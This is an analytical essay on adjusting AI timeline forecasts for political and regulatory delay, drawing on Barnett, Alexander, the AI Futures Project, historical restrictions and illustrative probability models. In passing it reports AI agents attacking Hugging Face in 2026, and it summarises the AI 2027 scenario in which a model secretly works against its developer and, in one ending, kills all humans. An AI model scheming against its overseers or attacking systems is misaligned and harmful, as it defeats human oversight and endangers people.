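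The AI Futures Project bases its current forecasts partly on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. Kokotajlo, the group's head, thinks the uplift is now 2. He expects the excess over 1 to double every five months, and guesses that the group's Automated Coder milestone corresponds to an uplift of about 20. The excess therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026, and puts the milestone in May 2028. If the uplift today is only 1.04, which Kokotajlo considers roughly the lowest plausible value, the same calculation gives spring 2030. Uncertainty about today's uplift can therefore shift the date by two years, even before political constraints are considered.

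That August, the group announced that its forecasts assume progress as fast as is technically feasible, for example with no government intervention to slow it. It admitted that it had been unclear about this before. Its supporting documents had implied that the authors adjusted for non-technical slowdowns, but they had not thought much about the question, and some had explicitly assumed the opposite. The change makes the group's older dates hard to compare with its new ones, because an author who stops allowing for regulation will forecast an earlier date even if their view of the technology has not changed.

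The group chose a conditional forecast because it considers this more informative than trying to weigh the likelihood of various degrees of slowdown. There is a good case for this. A legislator deciding whether to restrict training needs to know what will happen without the restriction, but an unconditional forecast already includes a guess about what the legislator will do. Conditional forecasts also let people who disagree about politics compare their views of the technology. The group recently changed its model to simulate the leading AI system's training run, partly to estimate the effects of policies that reduce compute.

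The main objection came from Matthew Barnett, an AI forecaster (not the Barnett whose studies of compute caps appear earlier). In a 2022 comment to Cotra, he pointed out that if regulation delays AI by 20 years, every conditional forecast will look bad in hindsight because it left out one of the most important factors. He accepted that such a forecast isn't misleading if the author states the condition. But a conditional date is the wrong number for someone choosing a career, a pension or a site for a power station, who needs to know what will happen.

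A forecast is also difficult to test once its condition has failed. OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some training in 2026 for safety reasons, so AI was already progressing slightly more slowly than it technically could. If no company has an Automated Coder by the group's median date, the group's members could blame the pauses, and nobody could easily prove them wrong. They could avoid this by saying in advance how much a pause of a given length would delay the milestone.

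Extrapolating a trend also leaves some politics in the forecast. Local opposition was already delaying some data centres in 2025, and export controls had restricted China's access to chips since 2022. A forecaster who extends the growth of those years assumes that resistance will stay about the same.

### Matthew Barnett's estimate of the delay

Barnett first argued for long timelines in an essay that gave three reasons. Technologies usually take decades to spread after their invention. People overestimate how general current AI is, as they did in the 1950s and 1960s when they thought a machine that played chess well could do much else too. And regulation would slow AI down, as it had slowed nuclear energy. He found it hard to see how transformative AI could arrive within 50 years, and thought these effects would add a few decades even to a fairly optimistic version of Cotra's forecast.

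Readers who accepted much of the argument still thought the number was too high. One replied that the same reasons applied to smartphones and reusable rockets, and that 40 years earlier they would have justified a 50-year forecast for AI. He would add about five years. Another reader, who agreed with Barnett about slow adoption and regulation, chose about the same figure. None of them calculated it, so the range from five years to several decades reflects people's different judgments of the same three considerations.

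Barnett's 2022 comment to Cotra focused on regulation. He argued that to transform the economy, AI would have to take over many decisions that managers now make, and he doubted that officials and voters would let that happen. He conceded that governments had let cars, aeroplanes, electricity and computers spread with few rules. But they had tightly restricted nuclear power, human cloning and human genetic engineering, which had comparable potential to change how people live. Restricting AI was also practical, because chip factories cost billions of dollars and are hard to hide from international inspectors. The 2020 lockdowns had shown that frightened governments could act quickly.

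That December, in *Updating my AI timelines*, he cut the expected delay from 20 years to between 3 and 10. He still thought other forecasters underrated regulation, but he was less sure the delays would last. He cited no new evidence about regulation, so the smaller figure is also a judgement. His unconditional median for transformative AI became about 2047. If nothing went wrong, he would bet weakly on a date before 2039.

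Regulation explains only part of this gap of about eight years. Barnett also allowed for unrelated catastrophes and for a 15% chance that he and other forecasters were fundamentally wrong about the subject. If that 15% goes to worlds where transformative AI doesn't arrive in any relevant period, this allowance alone moves the unconditional median to the point where the conditional forecast reaches 59% (0.5/0.85 = 0.59).

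A delay of 3 to 10 years is much longer than most measures that governments have considered would cause. In the comments on Barnett's post, one reader estimated that a worldwide 100% tax on AI chips would cause a delay of only months. That is plausible, since the tax would halve the number of chips a developer's budget buys, a one-off loss equal to about five months of growth. Another participant saw more than a 10% chance of controls that would leave the largest developers with less than 1% of the effective compute they could otherwise use. If growth then resumed at its old rate, even a 99% loss of training compute would cause a delay of only 2.9 years, or 1.7 years if the loss applied to effective compute growing 15-fold a year.

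A one-off loss would have to reduce training compute by a factor of almost ten million to cause a ten-year delay. Barnett's range therefore makes sense only if governments stop large training runs for years or limit the growth of compute for a long time. Blocked data-centre projects on the scale seen in 2026 would cause a far shorter delay.

### Whether governments would act in time

Several people who replied to Barnett doubted that governments would slow AI development at all. One argued that people dismiss each new ability once a machine has it, as they did with the language model GPT-3 and with AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. They might therefore not demand regulation until human-level AI already exists, which would be too late. On this view, the atomic bomb was a lucky exception, because Hiroshima showed everyone the danger while there were still very few nuclear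 weapons.

The events of 2026 partly support this argument. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was the kind of alarm that Barnett's critics doubted would come. It prompted a Senate inquiry and helped persuade companies to pause some training. But the public seems to have paid little attention. When the AI Futures Project compared the predictions in *AI 2027* with events, its largest error was about how prominent AI would be in public opinion. The survey it had chosen as a measure showed no increase, though the group suspects that it chose a poor measure. Voters did turn against data centres, mainly over local burdens and bills, so political restrictions can begin without alarm about AI itself, though these may be the wrong restrictions to delay AI by years.

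Competition is another reason to doubt a long delay. If the first country to build very capable AI gains a decisive advantage, each government will speed up development as such AI gets closer. A commenter on Barnett's early essay applied this to economic growth: if China banned an AI system that could run mines and factories while Australia allowed it, Australia could overtake China's industrial output within ten years, and China would have to allow it too. Barnett thought this view of international cooperation was too pessimistic. Bertrand Russell had believed that only a world government could stop countries from building and using nuclear weapons, yet about ten countries have them today, far fewer than could build them. Another participant pointed out that the argument would rule out excessive regulation of anything valuable, but such regulation plainly exists, since regulators who block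 a profitable technology don't lose the profit themselves.

This reply works better for ordinary regulation than for a race between two governments. A president deciding whether to stop all large training runs will certainly consider competition with China, which a county commissioner can ignore when turning down a data centre. National restrictions of this kind are the ones that could cause a delay of several years.

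The third objection was that politics would wreck any response. The commenter cited Covid-19, when a strong initial reaction soon faded and precautions became a partisan issue. He thought many Americans would support a dangerous technology just because it might hurt the other side. Barnett replied that partisanship was probably not the reason the restrictions faded, since they faded in almost every country, including ones with less partisan politics. He added that rules on manufacturing a technology have historically lasted longer than lockdowns did. In 2026 the dispute over data centres was less partisan than this objection would suggest, since many Republican candidates also moved towards restriction, though a measure that both parties support is not necessarily strict.

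Barnett was predicting regulation, not recommending it. He said at the time that he was quite pessimistic about heavy-handed regulation of AI.

### Later estimates

Barnett's dates have become earlier. The *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* says that he expected AI to transform the economy in 10 to 15 years, while his colleague Ege Erdil expected it to take 30 to 35 years or more. (The person who posted the summary had not heard the recording.) The summary attributes this gap to their different views of how hard it will be to build AI that can act independently over long periods, not to regulation. But in 2023 Barnett argued that ordinary regulation, tightened step by step, might stop AI research for 50 years, although an indefinite pause would probably require a worldwide police state.

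In *My AI Opinions* (2026), Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten forecasts the technology and the politics separately. He puts a 50% chance on AI able to do 90% of knowledge jobs by 2034, assuming no nuclear war and no international pause. He gives a 40% chance that the United States and China will agree to a well-designed pause before AI becomes too powerful for people to stop. He thinks such a pause could gain 20 to 50 years.

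These numbers are hard to combine because the pause might begin after AI can already do the jobs. Alexander thinks there is an even chance that the point of no return will come at least ten years after AI reaches that ability. The chance of reaching his milestone by 2034 would fall from 50% to 30% if every pause began before AI could do the jobs and lasted at least 20 years, but it would stay at 50% if every pause began afterward. His figures are compatible with any value in between.

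*AI does not absolve us of helping animals* makes an unconditional forecast based mainly on politics. Its author expects cautious regulation to restrict AI sharply within their lifetime, much as it restricted nuclear power, and therefore gives the subject no professional attention.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Central forecast | Treatment of politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | Transformative AI | About 2050 | Leaves out events that halt research |
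| Barnett, December 2022 | World economy growing more than 30% a year, or a comparable event | About 2047 | Includes a regulatory delay of 3 to 10 years |
| Alexander, 2026 | AI able to do 90% of knowledge jobs | 2034 | Assumes no international pause |
| Kokotajlo's simple calculation, August 2026 | Automated Coder | May 2028 | Assumes progress as fast as technically feasible |

The 19 years between Barnett's date and Kokotajlo's are mostly not about politics. Their milestones differ, and Barnett wrote before OpenAI released GPT-4.

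### What past restrictions show about the length of a delay

People who expect a long delay most often cite nuclear power. In 1973 the US Atomic Energy Commission projected that reactors would supply 55.8% of the country's electricity by 2000. They have supplied about 20% since the late 1980s. Work began on the Shearon Harris plant in 1978, and no US reactor started after that was completed until Vogtle 3 in Georgia in 2023. Vogtle 3 took ten years to build, and Watts Bar 2 in Tennessee took 43 years, from 1973 to 2016.

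Regulation's share of the 45 years between 1978 and 2023 is disputed, so the whole period should not be counted as regulatory delay. Barnett blamed burdensome rules for most of the high cost of reactors, and one of his supporters claimed that better rules could make nuclear power ten times cheaper than existing sources. A critic responded with cost figures from the investment bank Lazard. Reactors whose construction costs had already been paid off produced electricity at about $29 per megawatt-hour, while solar power cost as little as $31 and gas $28. Nuclear power would therefore not have been ten times cheaper even if reactors had cost nothing to build. The figures contradict the tenfold claim but not Barnett's, since safety rules also raise the cost of running a reactor and could still explain most of the cost of building one.

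The timing also suggests more than one cause. The Atomic Energy Commission had already lowered its projection by 1973, two years before the creation of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which critics usually blame.

Nuclear power shows that a country can nearly stop building something without banning it, if each new requirement adds to the cost. Restrictions on data centres could accumulate in the same way. The history of nuclear power also suggests that restrictions in a leading country can slow research elsewhere, since countries that still build reactors mostly use types designed before 1970. But utilities that gave up on reactors could sell the same electricity by burning coal or gas, whereas an AI company has no comparable substitute for compute. Nuclear restrictions also applied to each plant separately, while an AI company can copy a trained model at almost no cost.

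Human cloning is closer to a complete halt. Nobody is known to have cloned a person, even though researchers have cloned other mammals since the 1990s. In a related field, one researcher in China created genetically modified babies, and the authorities arrested him. A shared taboo has worked for decades without an international enforcement body, even across countries that agree on little else.

Cloning differs from AI mainly in who would benefit from breaking the rules. A cloned baby offers no quick profit or military advantage, and no large industry existed to oppose the bans. AI already attracts enormous investment, and both Washington and Beijing regard it as a strategic asset. One of Barnett's critics argued that governments have successfully restricted technologies when they were still undeveloped or when everyone was panicking. By that standard, restricting AI as they did cloning would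 have been much easier in 2015 than it is now. However, frontier training is easier to detect than cloning because it requires thousands of chips that inspectors can find, rather than just a laboratory.

The history of driverless cars suggests a shorter delay. Alexander estimates that regulation has held back Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, by only about five years. He uses this as evidence that AI will eventually overcome similar obstacles in other industries. However, *Lab vs. Life* attributes much of the slow development of driverless cars to engineers' need for field trials to collect data for the next version of the software. In one case, Waymo cars crowded into a parking area at night and began honking at one another, a fault nobody had found in advance. Regulators and engineers were often waiting for the same test miles, so some of the five-year delay would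 have happened even without regulation.

Regulators also judged these cars one place at a time, after companies had built them. The precedent is useful for estimating how long AI will take to enter medicine or law, but it is of little use for forecasting training runs, which developers in most places can start without anyone's approval.

| Case | Length | What authorities restricted | Main difference from training compute |
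|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear power | 45 years between a start in 1978 and the next newly started reactor to be completed | Construction and operation of each plant | Utilities had other ways to make the same product |
| Human cloning | Decades, and continuing | The activity itself | Little profit or military value |
| Driverless cars | About five years, by Alexander's estimate | Use on public roads | Applies after development |

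The estimate depends heavily on which cases are chosen. Lists of restricted technologies also include geoengineering, biological weapons and trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test vaccines. People who compile such lists look for technologies that were held back, and long restrictions are easier to remember than short ones. If 10 technologies out of 100 met restrictions lasting 50 years and the other 90 met none, the average delay would be five years and the most likely delay would be zero. Someone who studied only the ten restricted technologies would predict a delay of 50 years.

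Including every technology would bias the estimate in the other direction, because many technologies, such as ballpoint pens, give nobody a reason to ban them. The relevant comparison is with technologies that frighten people, make a lot of money and have important military uses, but there are too few of these to calculate a reliable average. Some technologies on the lists may also have failed for commercial reasons. Counting only the years so far understates how long bans that are still in force will last. Cloning, for example, might remain banned for another century or become legal in ten years.

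These cases therefore support including some chance of a decades-long delay in a forecast. They aren't enough to estimate how large that chance should be, and none of them is a good reason to choose five or ten years for a restriction on training compute.

### Adding an uncertain delay to a published forecast

Instead of adding the same number of years in every case, a forecaster can give a probability to the delay. Let F(*t*) be the conditional chance that a milestone arrives by date *t*. If there is a chance *p* of a delay of *D* years, the unconditional chance is

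G(*t*) = (1 − *p*) × F(*t*) + *p* × F(*t* − *D*)

Brendan Halstead, another forecaster at the AI Futures Project, gives a 60% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035, assuming progress as fast as technically feasible. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that there is a 40% chance of a five-year political delay. With the delay, an Automated Coder arrives by January 2035 only if it would otherwise have arrived by January 2030. The unconditional chance for 2035 is then

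0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 60% = 72%

The loss of eight points is smaller than many people would expect from a five-year delay, because most of Halstead's probability falls before 2030. A milestone due in 2028, for example, would arrive in 2033, still before 2035. The chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 falls much further, from 60% to 0.6 × 60% = 36%, because no company had one in January 2025 and F is therefore zero at that date.

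The table shows the chance of an Automated Coder by January 2035 under other assumptions.

| Chance of a delay | Five-year delay | Ten-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 80% |
| 20% | 76% | 64% |
| 40% | 72% | 48% |
| 60% | 68% | 32% |
| Certain | 60% | 0% |

The length of the delay matters more here than its probability. A 20% chance of a ten-year delay reduces the forecast by twice as much as a 40% chance of a five-year delay, although the expected delay is two years in both cases. Barnett's range of 3 to 10 years is therefore too wide for a useful 2035 forecast unless the forecaster says how likely each length is.

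Technical doubts can lower a forecast about as much as the illustrative political delay, which lowered it by eight points. With Halstead's own inputs, the group's model gave 70% by 2030 and nearly 90% by 2035. He lowered both by about ten points, mostly because the model might be missing something.

The formula assumes that a delay is equally likely whether AI progresses quickly or slowly, which is doubtful. Alexander thinks pauses are more likely if AI takes longer, because governments then have more time and more warnings. A five-year delay affects the 2035 figure only if the Automated Coder would otherwise have arrived between 2030 and 2035, which has a 20% chance in Halstead's forecast. If governments caused a delay in 80% of those cases, the unconditional chance of having one by 2035 would be 64% instead of 72%. If an Automated Coder would otherwise arrive in 2027, few legislatures could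 act in time, so the 36% figure for 2030 is probably too low.

A fixed delay also suits only some restrictions, such as a pause in training or a one-off loss of chips. A restriction that slows compute growth delays later milestones more than earlier ones. If training compute grew 2.5× a year instead of 5× from August 2026, and algorithmic progress slowed in proportion, a milestone due in January 2030 would arrive about two and a half years late, and one due in January 2035 more than six years late. If algorithms kept improving at their old rate, the delays would be about 1.2 and 2.9 years. A fixed five-year delay would be too long for the 2030 milestone under either assumption.

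So far, no political measure has caused anything like the five-year delay in the example. The longest company pause with a clear length, Anthropic's postponement of its next model, was planned to last at least six weeks. Anyone who puts the chance of a five-year delay at 40% is predicting a kind of restriction that no major government has yet imposed.

### Delays to training and delays to use

Regulation can delay the training of a capable model or delay people's use of it. Barnett's 2022 forecast combines the two delays because he defined transformative AI mainly by its effect on economic growth. A law that kept AI out of hospitals, courts and public offices could delay that milestone by years without reducing the compute used for training. Barnett noted that AI could become highly competent and dangerous well before economic growth reached that level.

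The Automated Coder milestone depends on how useful a model is in the AI company's own engineering, so rules on selling or using AI elsewhere hardly affect it. It would therefore be a mistake to add Barnett's delay of 3 to 10 years to a forecast of this milestone, since much of that delay could concern the wider economy.

Alexander separates the stages more clearly. He defines the diffusion gap as the time between AI being able to do 90% of knowledge jobs and AI doing half of them, and gives it an even chance of lasting less than ten years. If it lasts longer, he thinks regulation will almost certainly be the reason. He also expects AI to surpass the best human experts in most fields before ordinary use catches up. If he is right, strict rules on the use of AI could leave the economy looking normal while laboratories held systems far more capable than anything the public had seen.

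How much AI could speed up growth depends heavily on how many jobs need physical equipment. A commenter on Barnett's early essay noted that Americans worked from home on an average of 5.8 days a month in 2020. He calculated that productivity would rise by about 29% if AI took over all of that work within a year, just under the 30% growth in Barnett's later definition. Reaching 30% would probably also require robots, vehicles and factories, which regulators can delay one site at a time.

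Some of Barnett's critics thought governments would find it much easier to restrict use than development. One argued that politicians get angry about software that affects their voters, but not about code that engineers are testing in an office. A participant in the discussion of *Updating my AI timelines* concluded that regulation would therefore probably delay the automation of jobs without much delaying the point at which AI could cause a catastrophe. Development has since become a target too. Anthropic and the AI Futures Project proposed limits on training in 2026, but none of those limits is law.

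Rules on how AI is used can still slow training indirectly. AI companies pay for new chips with revenue from customers and money from investors who expect more customers. If regulation kept AI out of a large industry, both sources would shrink and the next training run would be smaller. Restrictions can also deprive developers of data from real use, which was a serious problem for driverless cars. The lack of such data matters less for coding, because an AI company can test a coding model on its own software.

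## Forecasts in which politics reacts to AI progress

AI progress changes the chance that governments will restrict AI. More capable models can take more jobs and cause worse accidents, and larger training runs need more data centres, each with neighbours who may object. These effects raise public concern, which can lead to restrictions that slow further progress. A forecast that includes this feedback has to predict AI progress and the political reaction together. Adding the same five years to every forecast date leaves the feedback out, because it treats politics as independent of the technology.

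### How progress raises and lowers the chance of a restriction

The reaction can begin inside an AI company. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that rapid progress had set off a debate at OpenAI about how fast the company could safely move. Days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Axios quoted the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as writing that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer.

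The public reacts less predictably. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) points out that policy depends on how highly people rank an issue among the country's problems, and that AI ranks low although most people favour strong regulation. In a poll by The Argument, a political magazine, a quarter of voters thought AI could lead to human extinction but did not rank it as an important issue, and only 6% put AI among their top two. The magazine's analysts argued that the danger stays theoretical until people see effects in their own lives, after which opinion can move quickly. Concern therefore depends more on visible harm than on capability, so an accident with an older model could alarm the public more than a better model that a company keeps for internal research.

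Progress also makes AI more valuable, and therefore harder to restrict. In June 2026, the Miami Herald's *Econometer* asked 14 economists and executives, mostly from San Diego, whether the backlash against AI was enough to slow its momentum. Thirteen said no, citing the money already invested, competition with China and the military's growing reliance on AI. One noted that buyers of memory chips were signing long-term contracts, which would make the industry even harder to slow. Alan Gin of the University of San Diego disagreed, expecting opposition over noise, water and electricity to slow the spread of data centres. Of the thirteen who said no, one thought the backlash might slow construction and another thought regulation might slow AI without stopping it.

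AI progress could make local limits on construction more likely and a national limit on training less likely, because AI's military and economic value matters far more to a president than to county officials.

### Politics in *AI 2027*

Both effects appear in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a scenario about a fictional American company called OpenBrain. Lifland said on the AXRP podcast (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that the authors wanted the scenario to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail, and that a specific hypothesis can be valuable even if it is unlikely. The scenario describes one path in full and does not give the probability of each political event.

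| Date in the scenario | AI progress | Political reaction |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2026 | AI takes some jobs, especially from junior programmers | 10,000 people protest in Washington |
| February 2027 | A new model nearly matches the best human hackers, and China steals it | AI rises from fifth to second among the administration's priorities |
| July 2027 | OpenBrain releases a cheap model that can do most remote work | 60% of the public disapprove of OpenBrain and 25% approve; its rivals seek rules to slow it but fail |
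| August 2027 | AI systems do most AI research | The White House offers job training and unemployment insurance, and keeps racing China |
| October 2027 | A leaked memo warns that OpenBrain's newest model may be working against it | 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem; Congress issues subpoenas |

For most of AI 2027, public hostility does not slow AI. Kokotajlo and Lifland explain in a note that Congress and the courts are too slow, too divided or deferential to the president, and too poorly informed to stop OpenBrain. Secrecy adds to the delay, since OpenBrain automates coding in March 2027 but the public learns about its most dangerous model only in October. In the version where the race continues, superintelligence arrives in December, so voters have about two months to respond.

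The scenario splits when a committee of company and government representatives decides whether to keep using the suspect model. In the "race" ending, the committee keeps using it, and AI eventually kills all humans. In the "slowdown" ending, public pressure and the members' own fears lead the committee to vote 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain shuts the model down and builds a safer one that speeds up AI research 20-fold instead of 70-fold. As a result, it loses its two-month lead over China.

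However, America's computing power does not fall in the slowdown ending. The president uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the AI projects of five rival companies and sells most of their compute to OpenBrain, whose share of the world total rises from 20% to 50%. The United States and China discuss a pause but do not agree on one. If OpenBrain used the same fraction of its compute for training as before, its largest run could be 2.5 times as large, an increase that would take almost seven months at a growth rate of 5× a year. Political pressure can therefore slow the use of a dangerous model while increasing the size of the remaining company's training runs.

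The authors recommend neither ending. Their later proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A*, would use an international deal to spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade, Larsen told Axios (*First look*, 2026).

### How the political forecast has fared

The AI Futures Project grades *AI 2027* by comparing the speed of real progress with the scenario's. Its *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) put progress on measurable predictions at about 65% of the predicted pace. In August 2026 the group raised the estimate to roughly 70–90%.

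Compute was mostly on pace in the first grading, except possibly for the largest training run. The scenario's leading public model in late 2025 was trained with 10^27 FLOP, twice Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. The AI Futures Project thought that no leading company had trained anything substantially larger than GPT-4.5, though it was very unsure. It attributed the slower overall pace to technical factors such as weak gains on a coding benchmark and a lower estimate of how much AI was speeding up research. The 65% figure is therefore not evidence that politics had slowed AI.

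The first grading did not cover public opinion. In August the group said its biggest predictive error was on public salience, meaning how prominent AI is among people's concerns. The measure appears to be Gallup's (2026) monthly question, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" People answer in their own words, and Gallup sorts the answers into categories. One participant in Metaculus' *What percentage of Americans will consider AI or advancement of computers/technology* put all technology answers combined at under 0.5%, with no rise in three years.

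The group doubts the measure because AI seems much more prominent than it was a year earlier. This doubt is reasonable because someone who fears losing a job to AI may answer "unemployment", and someone angry about a data centre may answer "the cost of living". A war or rising prices can also keep AI's share of answers low while concern about AI grows. Gallup's separate survey with Bentley University did find that attitudes to AI worsened in 2026 after two years of improvement.

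But forecasters can too easily replace a measure after it gives an unwelcome result. Estimates of how much AI mattered in the midterms ranged from 1% to 57%, so a forecaster who chooses the poll afterwards can support almost any conclusion. The group could avoid this by naming a second measure now, well before October 2027, when the scenario's 20% figure can be checked.

A more important difference for compute is that the scenario's backlash is about jobs and dangerous models and takes effect through the federal government. The first actual binding restrictions, in 2026, came from towns that objected to data centers, while AI barely registered in responses to Gallup's question. National concern about AI is therefore a poor predictor of local limits on construction, though it may better predict whether Congress limits training.

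### What panels and markets have forecast

Participants on Metaculus, a site that pools volunteers' predictions, expect the Gallup measure to rise steeply. In July 2026, 96 of them estimated that 11.7% of Americans would name AI or computer technology as the most important problem in January 2028. That is over 20 times the reported share, and more than half the share *AI 2027* gives for three months earlier. Metaculus users may expect change too soon. Their estimate for the end of 2025, in *What percentage of Americans will identify computers/technology advancement*, was 1.15%, more than double the reported level. A vaguer Metaculus question, *When will concern about artificial intelligence go mainstream in the United States?* (2023), had a median forecast of April 2026, with a one-in-four chance of a date after October 2027.

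Traders on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, also expect AI to matter to voters in 2028. In March 2026, Manifold's *Will AI be among the top 5 most important issues for voters* stood at 66%. The ranking is based on the share of people who tell Gallup that an issue is extremely or very important to them. Another market, on whether AI will rank at least as high as abortion on Gallup's most-important-problem question in 2028, rose from 51% in December 2024 to 60% in May 2026. The choice of poll question can affect a market's result, because AI tends to score higher when pollsters ask about it directly than when people have to bring it up themselves. Gallup could also create a separate category for AI, so Manifold's *What % of Americans will identify computers/technology advancement* had to specify whether to add that category to the existing one.

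McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, goes further than the markets and predicts in *The Coming AI Backlash* that AI policy will be the most important issue of the 2028 presidential election, because disruption to jobs and security will arrive sooner than most people think.

These are all forecasts of attention to AI. A forecast of compute also requires an estimate of how Congress would respond to that attention. Suppose, for illustration, that AI has a 66% chance of becoming a top-five issue, and that Congress has a 20% chance of limiting training if it does and a 5% chance if it doesn't. The total chance of a limit is then 15%. If the 20% were 60%, the total would be 41%, so the result depends mostly on Congress's response, which the questions about attention don't cover.

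Forecasting questions about restrictions need strict resolution rules. "Will a leading AI company pause training?" would have resolved as yes after OpenAI's 11-day halt, and "Will a US city adopt a data-centre moratorium?" would have resolved as yes after Denton's 90-day pause, though neither had much effect on training compute. A useful question would state the restriction's minimum length, how much compute it must affect and whether voluntary measures count. Asking for the size of the largest training run on a given date avoids most of these problems.

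In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 80 superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) and 89 experts how much the largest AI experiment would spend on compute by 2024, 2030 and 2050. The median answers for 2024 were $35 million from the superforecasters and $60 million from the experts, as Hadshar reports in an analysis written with the institute. The superforecasters' answers implied that spending would then grow by roughly 6–11% a year and the experts' answers implied 6–20%, compared with Epoch AI's range of 34–91%.

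The panel's forecasts were far too low. Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, would have cost about $640 million at $2 per chip-hour and 40% utilisation. The participants whom Hadshar quotes attributed their low forecasts to flat training costs, cuts at technology companies, a shortage of text and cheaper hardware, not to politics. Rivalry between the United States and China was among the reasons given for expecting more spending.

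The same analysis does show how much a lasting limit on spending could matter. When Hadshar put the panel's figures into Epoch AI's model, the median date for transformative AI moved from 2036 to 2065 with the superforecasters' inputs and to 2052 with the experts'. Spending growth affected the date more than any other input.

Panels' forecasts about advanced AI itself usually already include political delay, because the questions ask what will happen. When asked directly, the superforecasters gave a 3.75% chance that the world economy would grow more than 15% in a single year by 2070, and the experts gave 16%. Epoch AI's model, using each group's own inputs, gave 53% and 65%. Regulation may explain part of the gap, but so may slow adoption or doubts about the model. Metaculus's questions about when the first general AI system will arrive also don't assume that governments won't intervene,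 so adding a regulatory delay to the answers could count it twice.

### What investment analysts expect

Some investment banks now treat public opposition as a limit on the growth of data centres. Morgan Stanley called it an emerging "binding constraint" in a note on the risks of the midterms for markets. Jefferies told clients that setbacks to data centres were "sapping confidence" among investors, according to Axios. In economics, a constraint binds when relaxing it would increase output. By that definition, opposition binds at particular sites, but the record leasing of late 2026 suggests that it does not yet constrain the industry as a whole.

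Banks earn fees when technology companies sell shares or borrow to build, which gives them a reason to be optimistic about construction. They also earn money when clients trade in response to new risks, so they have a reason to warn about those risks. Their warnings are still useful, because lenders and shareholders who believe them may withhold money before any government acts. But a warning about data-centre shares doesn't necessarily mean training compute will grow more slowly, since companies can respond by using more of their chips for training.

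### An illustrative hazard-rate model

A hazard rate is the chance that an event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. The example below uses invented rates to show what political feedback can do to a compute forecast. Training compute grows 5× a year until a binding restriction begins, then 2× a year. The chance that a restriction begins is 5% in 2027, 10% in 2028, 20% in 2029 and 30% in 2030, and it takes effect at the start of the year. The chance of no restriction by the end of 2030 is

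0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.70 = 48%

| Restriction begins | Probability | Compute at end of 2030 (end of 2026 = 1) | Share of unrestricted level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 5% | 16 | 3% |
| 2028 | 10% | 40 | 6% |
| 2029 | 17% | 100 | 16% |
| 2030 | 21% | 250 | 40% |
| Not by the end of 2030 | 48% | 625 | 100% |

The unrestricted path is the most likely outcome, but its probability is just under half. The median path therefore has a restriction in 2030 and is at 40% of the unrestricted level, or nearly seven months behind. If the chance of a restriction in 2030 were 26% instead of 30%, the chance of no restriction would be 51% and the median would rise to 100% of the unrestricted level. A forecaster should publish the whole distribution, since the median alone doesn't show how close the two cases are.

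The next table changes one assumption at a time. The average delay covers all outcomes, including those without a restriction.

| Change to the example | Chance that compute is unaffected by end of 2030 | Median share of unrestricted level | Average delay (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 40% | 7.1 |
| Yearly chances are half as high | 71% | 100% | 3.8 |
| Yearly chances are twice as high | 17% | 16% | 12.1 |
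| Compute grows 3.4× a year after the restriction | 48% | 68% | 3.0 |
| Compute stops growing after the restriction | 48% | 20% | 12.4 |
| The restriction lasts one year and does not return | 48% | 40% | 3.6 |
| The restriction takes a year to affect compute | 68% | 100% | 3.5 |
| Yearly chances come in reverse order, 30% first | 48% | 40% | 12.0 |

The likelihood of a restriction and its strength have similar effects on the average delay, but the likelihood has a larger effect on the median. A third important assumption is how fast compute would grow without politics. If chip supply alone held growth to 3.5× a year, compute would rise 150-fold by the end of 2030 instead of 625-fold. That reduction is larger than the median reduction from politics in the example.

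Slowing the growth of training compute to 2× a year would take a severe restriction, probably limits on chips or training runs. Even if the power used by US data centres stopped growing, instead of rising about 1.46× a year, training compute would still grow about 3.4× a year as long as chips and methods of using them kept improving at the same rate. The example's 52% chance of such a restriction by 2030 is therefore high if local opposition is the only cause. It is also higher than the 40% chance that Scott Alexander gives to a well-designed US–China pause, though his estimate has no fixed date and covers only one kind of restriction.

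The example still links the chances to calendar years. Assigning them instead to four successive stages of AI capability would include political feedback. If each stage lasts a year, the chance of passing all four without a restriction is still 48%. If progress is twice as fast, each stage lasts six months and the chance rises to 69%. If progress is half as fast, it falls to 23%. But a restriction by the end of 2028 is more likely with the faster progress, at 31% against 14.5% with one-year stages. Fast progress brings restrictions forward on the calendar but leaves governments less time to act before AI reaches a given level, and a fixed delay cannot represent this.

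AI progress could also make restriction less likely. If AI's military value reduced the chance of restriction at the last stage from 30% to 5%, the chance of no restriction at any stage would rise from 48% to 65%.

### How to avoid counting politics twice

Blocked data center sites and export controls already affect recent growth in compute. A forecaster who extends that growth and then subtracts the full effect of politics therefore counts the existing restrictions twice. The forecast should subtract only the effect of political changes since the period used to estimate the trend.

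If compute has been growing 4.5× a year and would have grown 5× without political resistance, then resistance has multiplied growth by 0.9. Doubling that resistance should reduce growth to 5 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 4.05× a year. Applying the doubled resistance to the observed 4.5× counts the existing resistance twice and gives 3.65×. This overestimates the time needed for a hundredfold increase by about three months, at 3.6 years instead of 3.3.

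The same mistake is possible with other forecasts. Goldman Sachs expects about 60% of next year's planned capacity to start on schedule. That figure already covers every cause of delay, so subtracting cancelled projects would count some of them twice. Kokotajlo thinks real progress is running at about 75% of the speed in *AI 2027*. Extrapolating from that speed already includes any slowdown the company pauses caused before he measured it.

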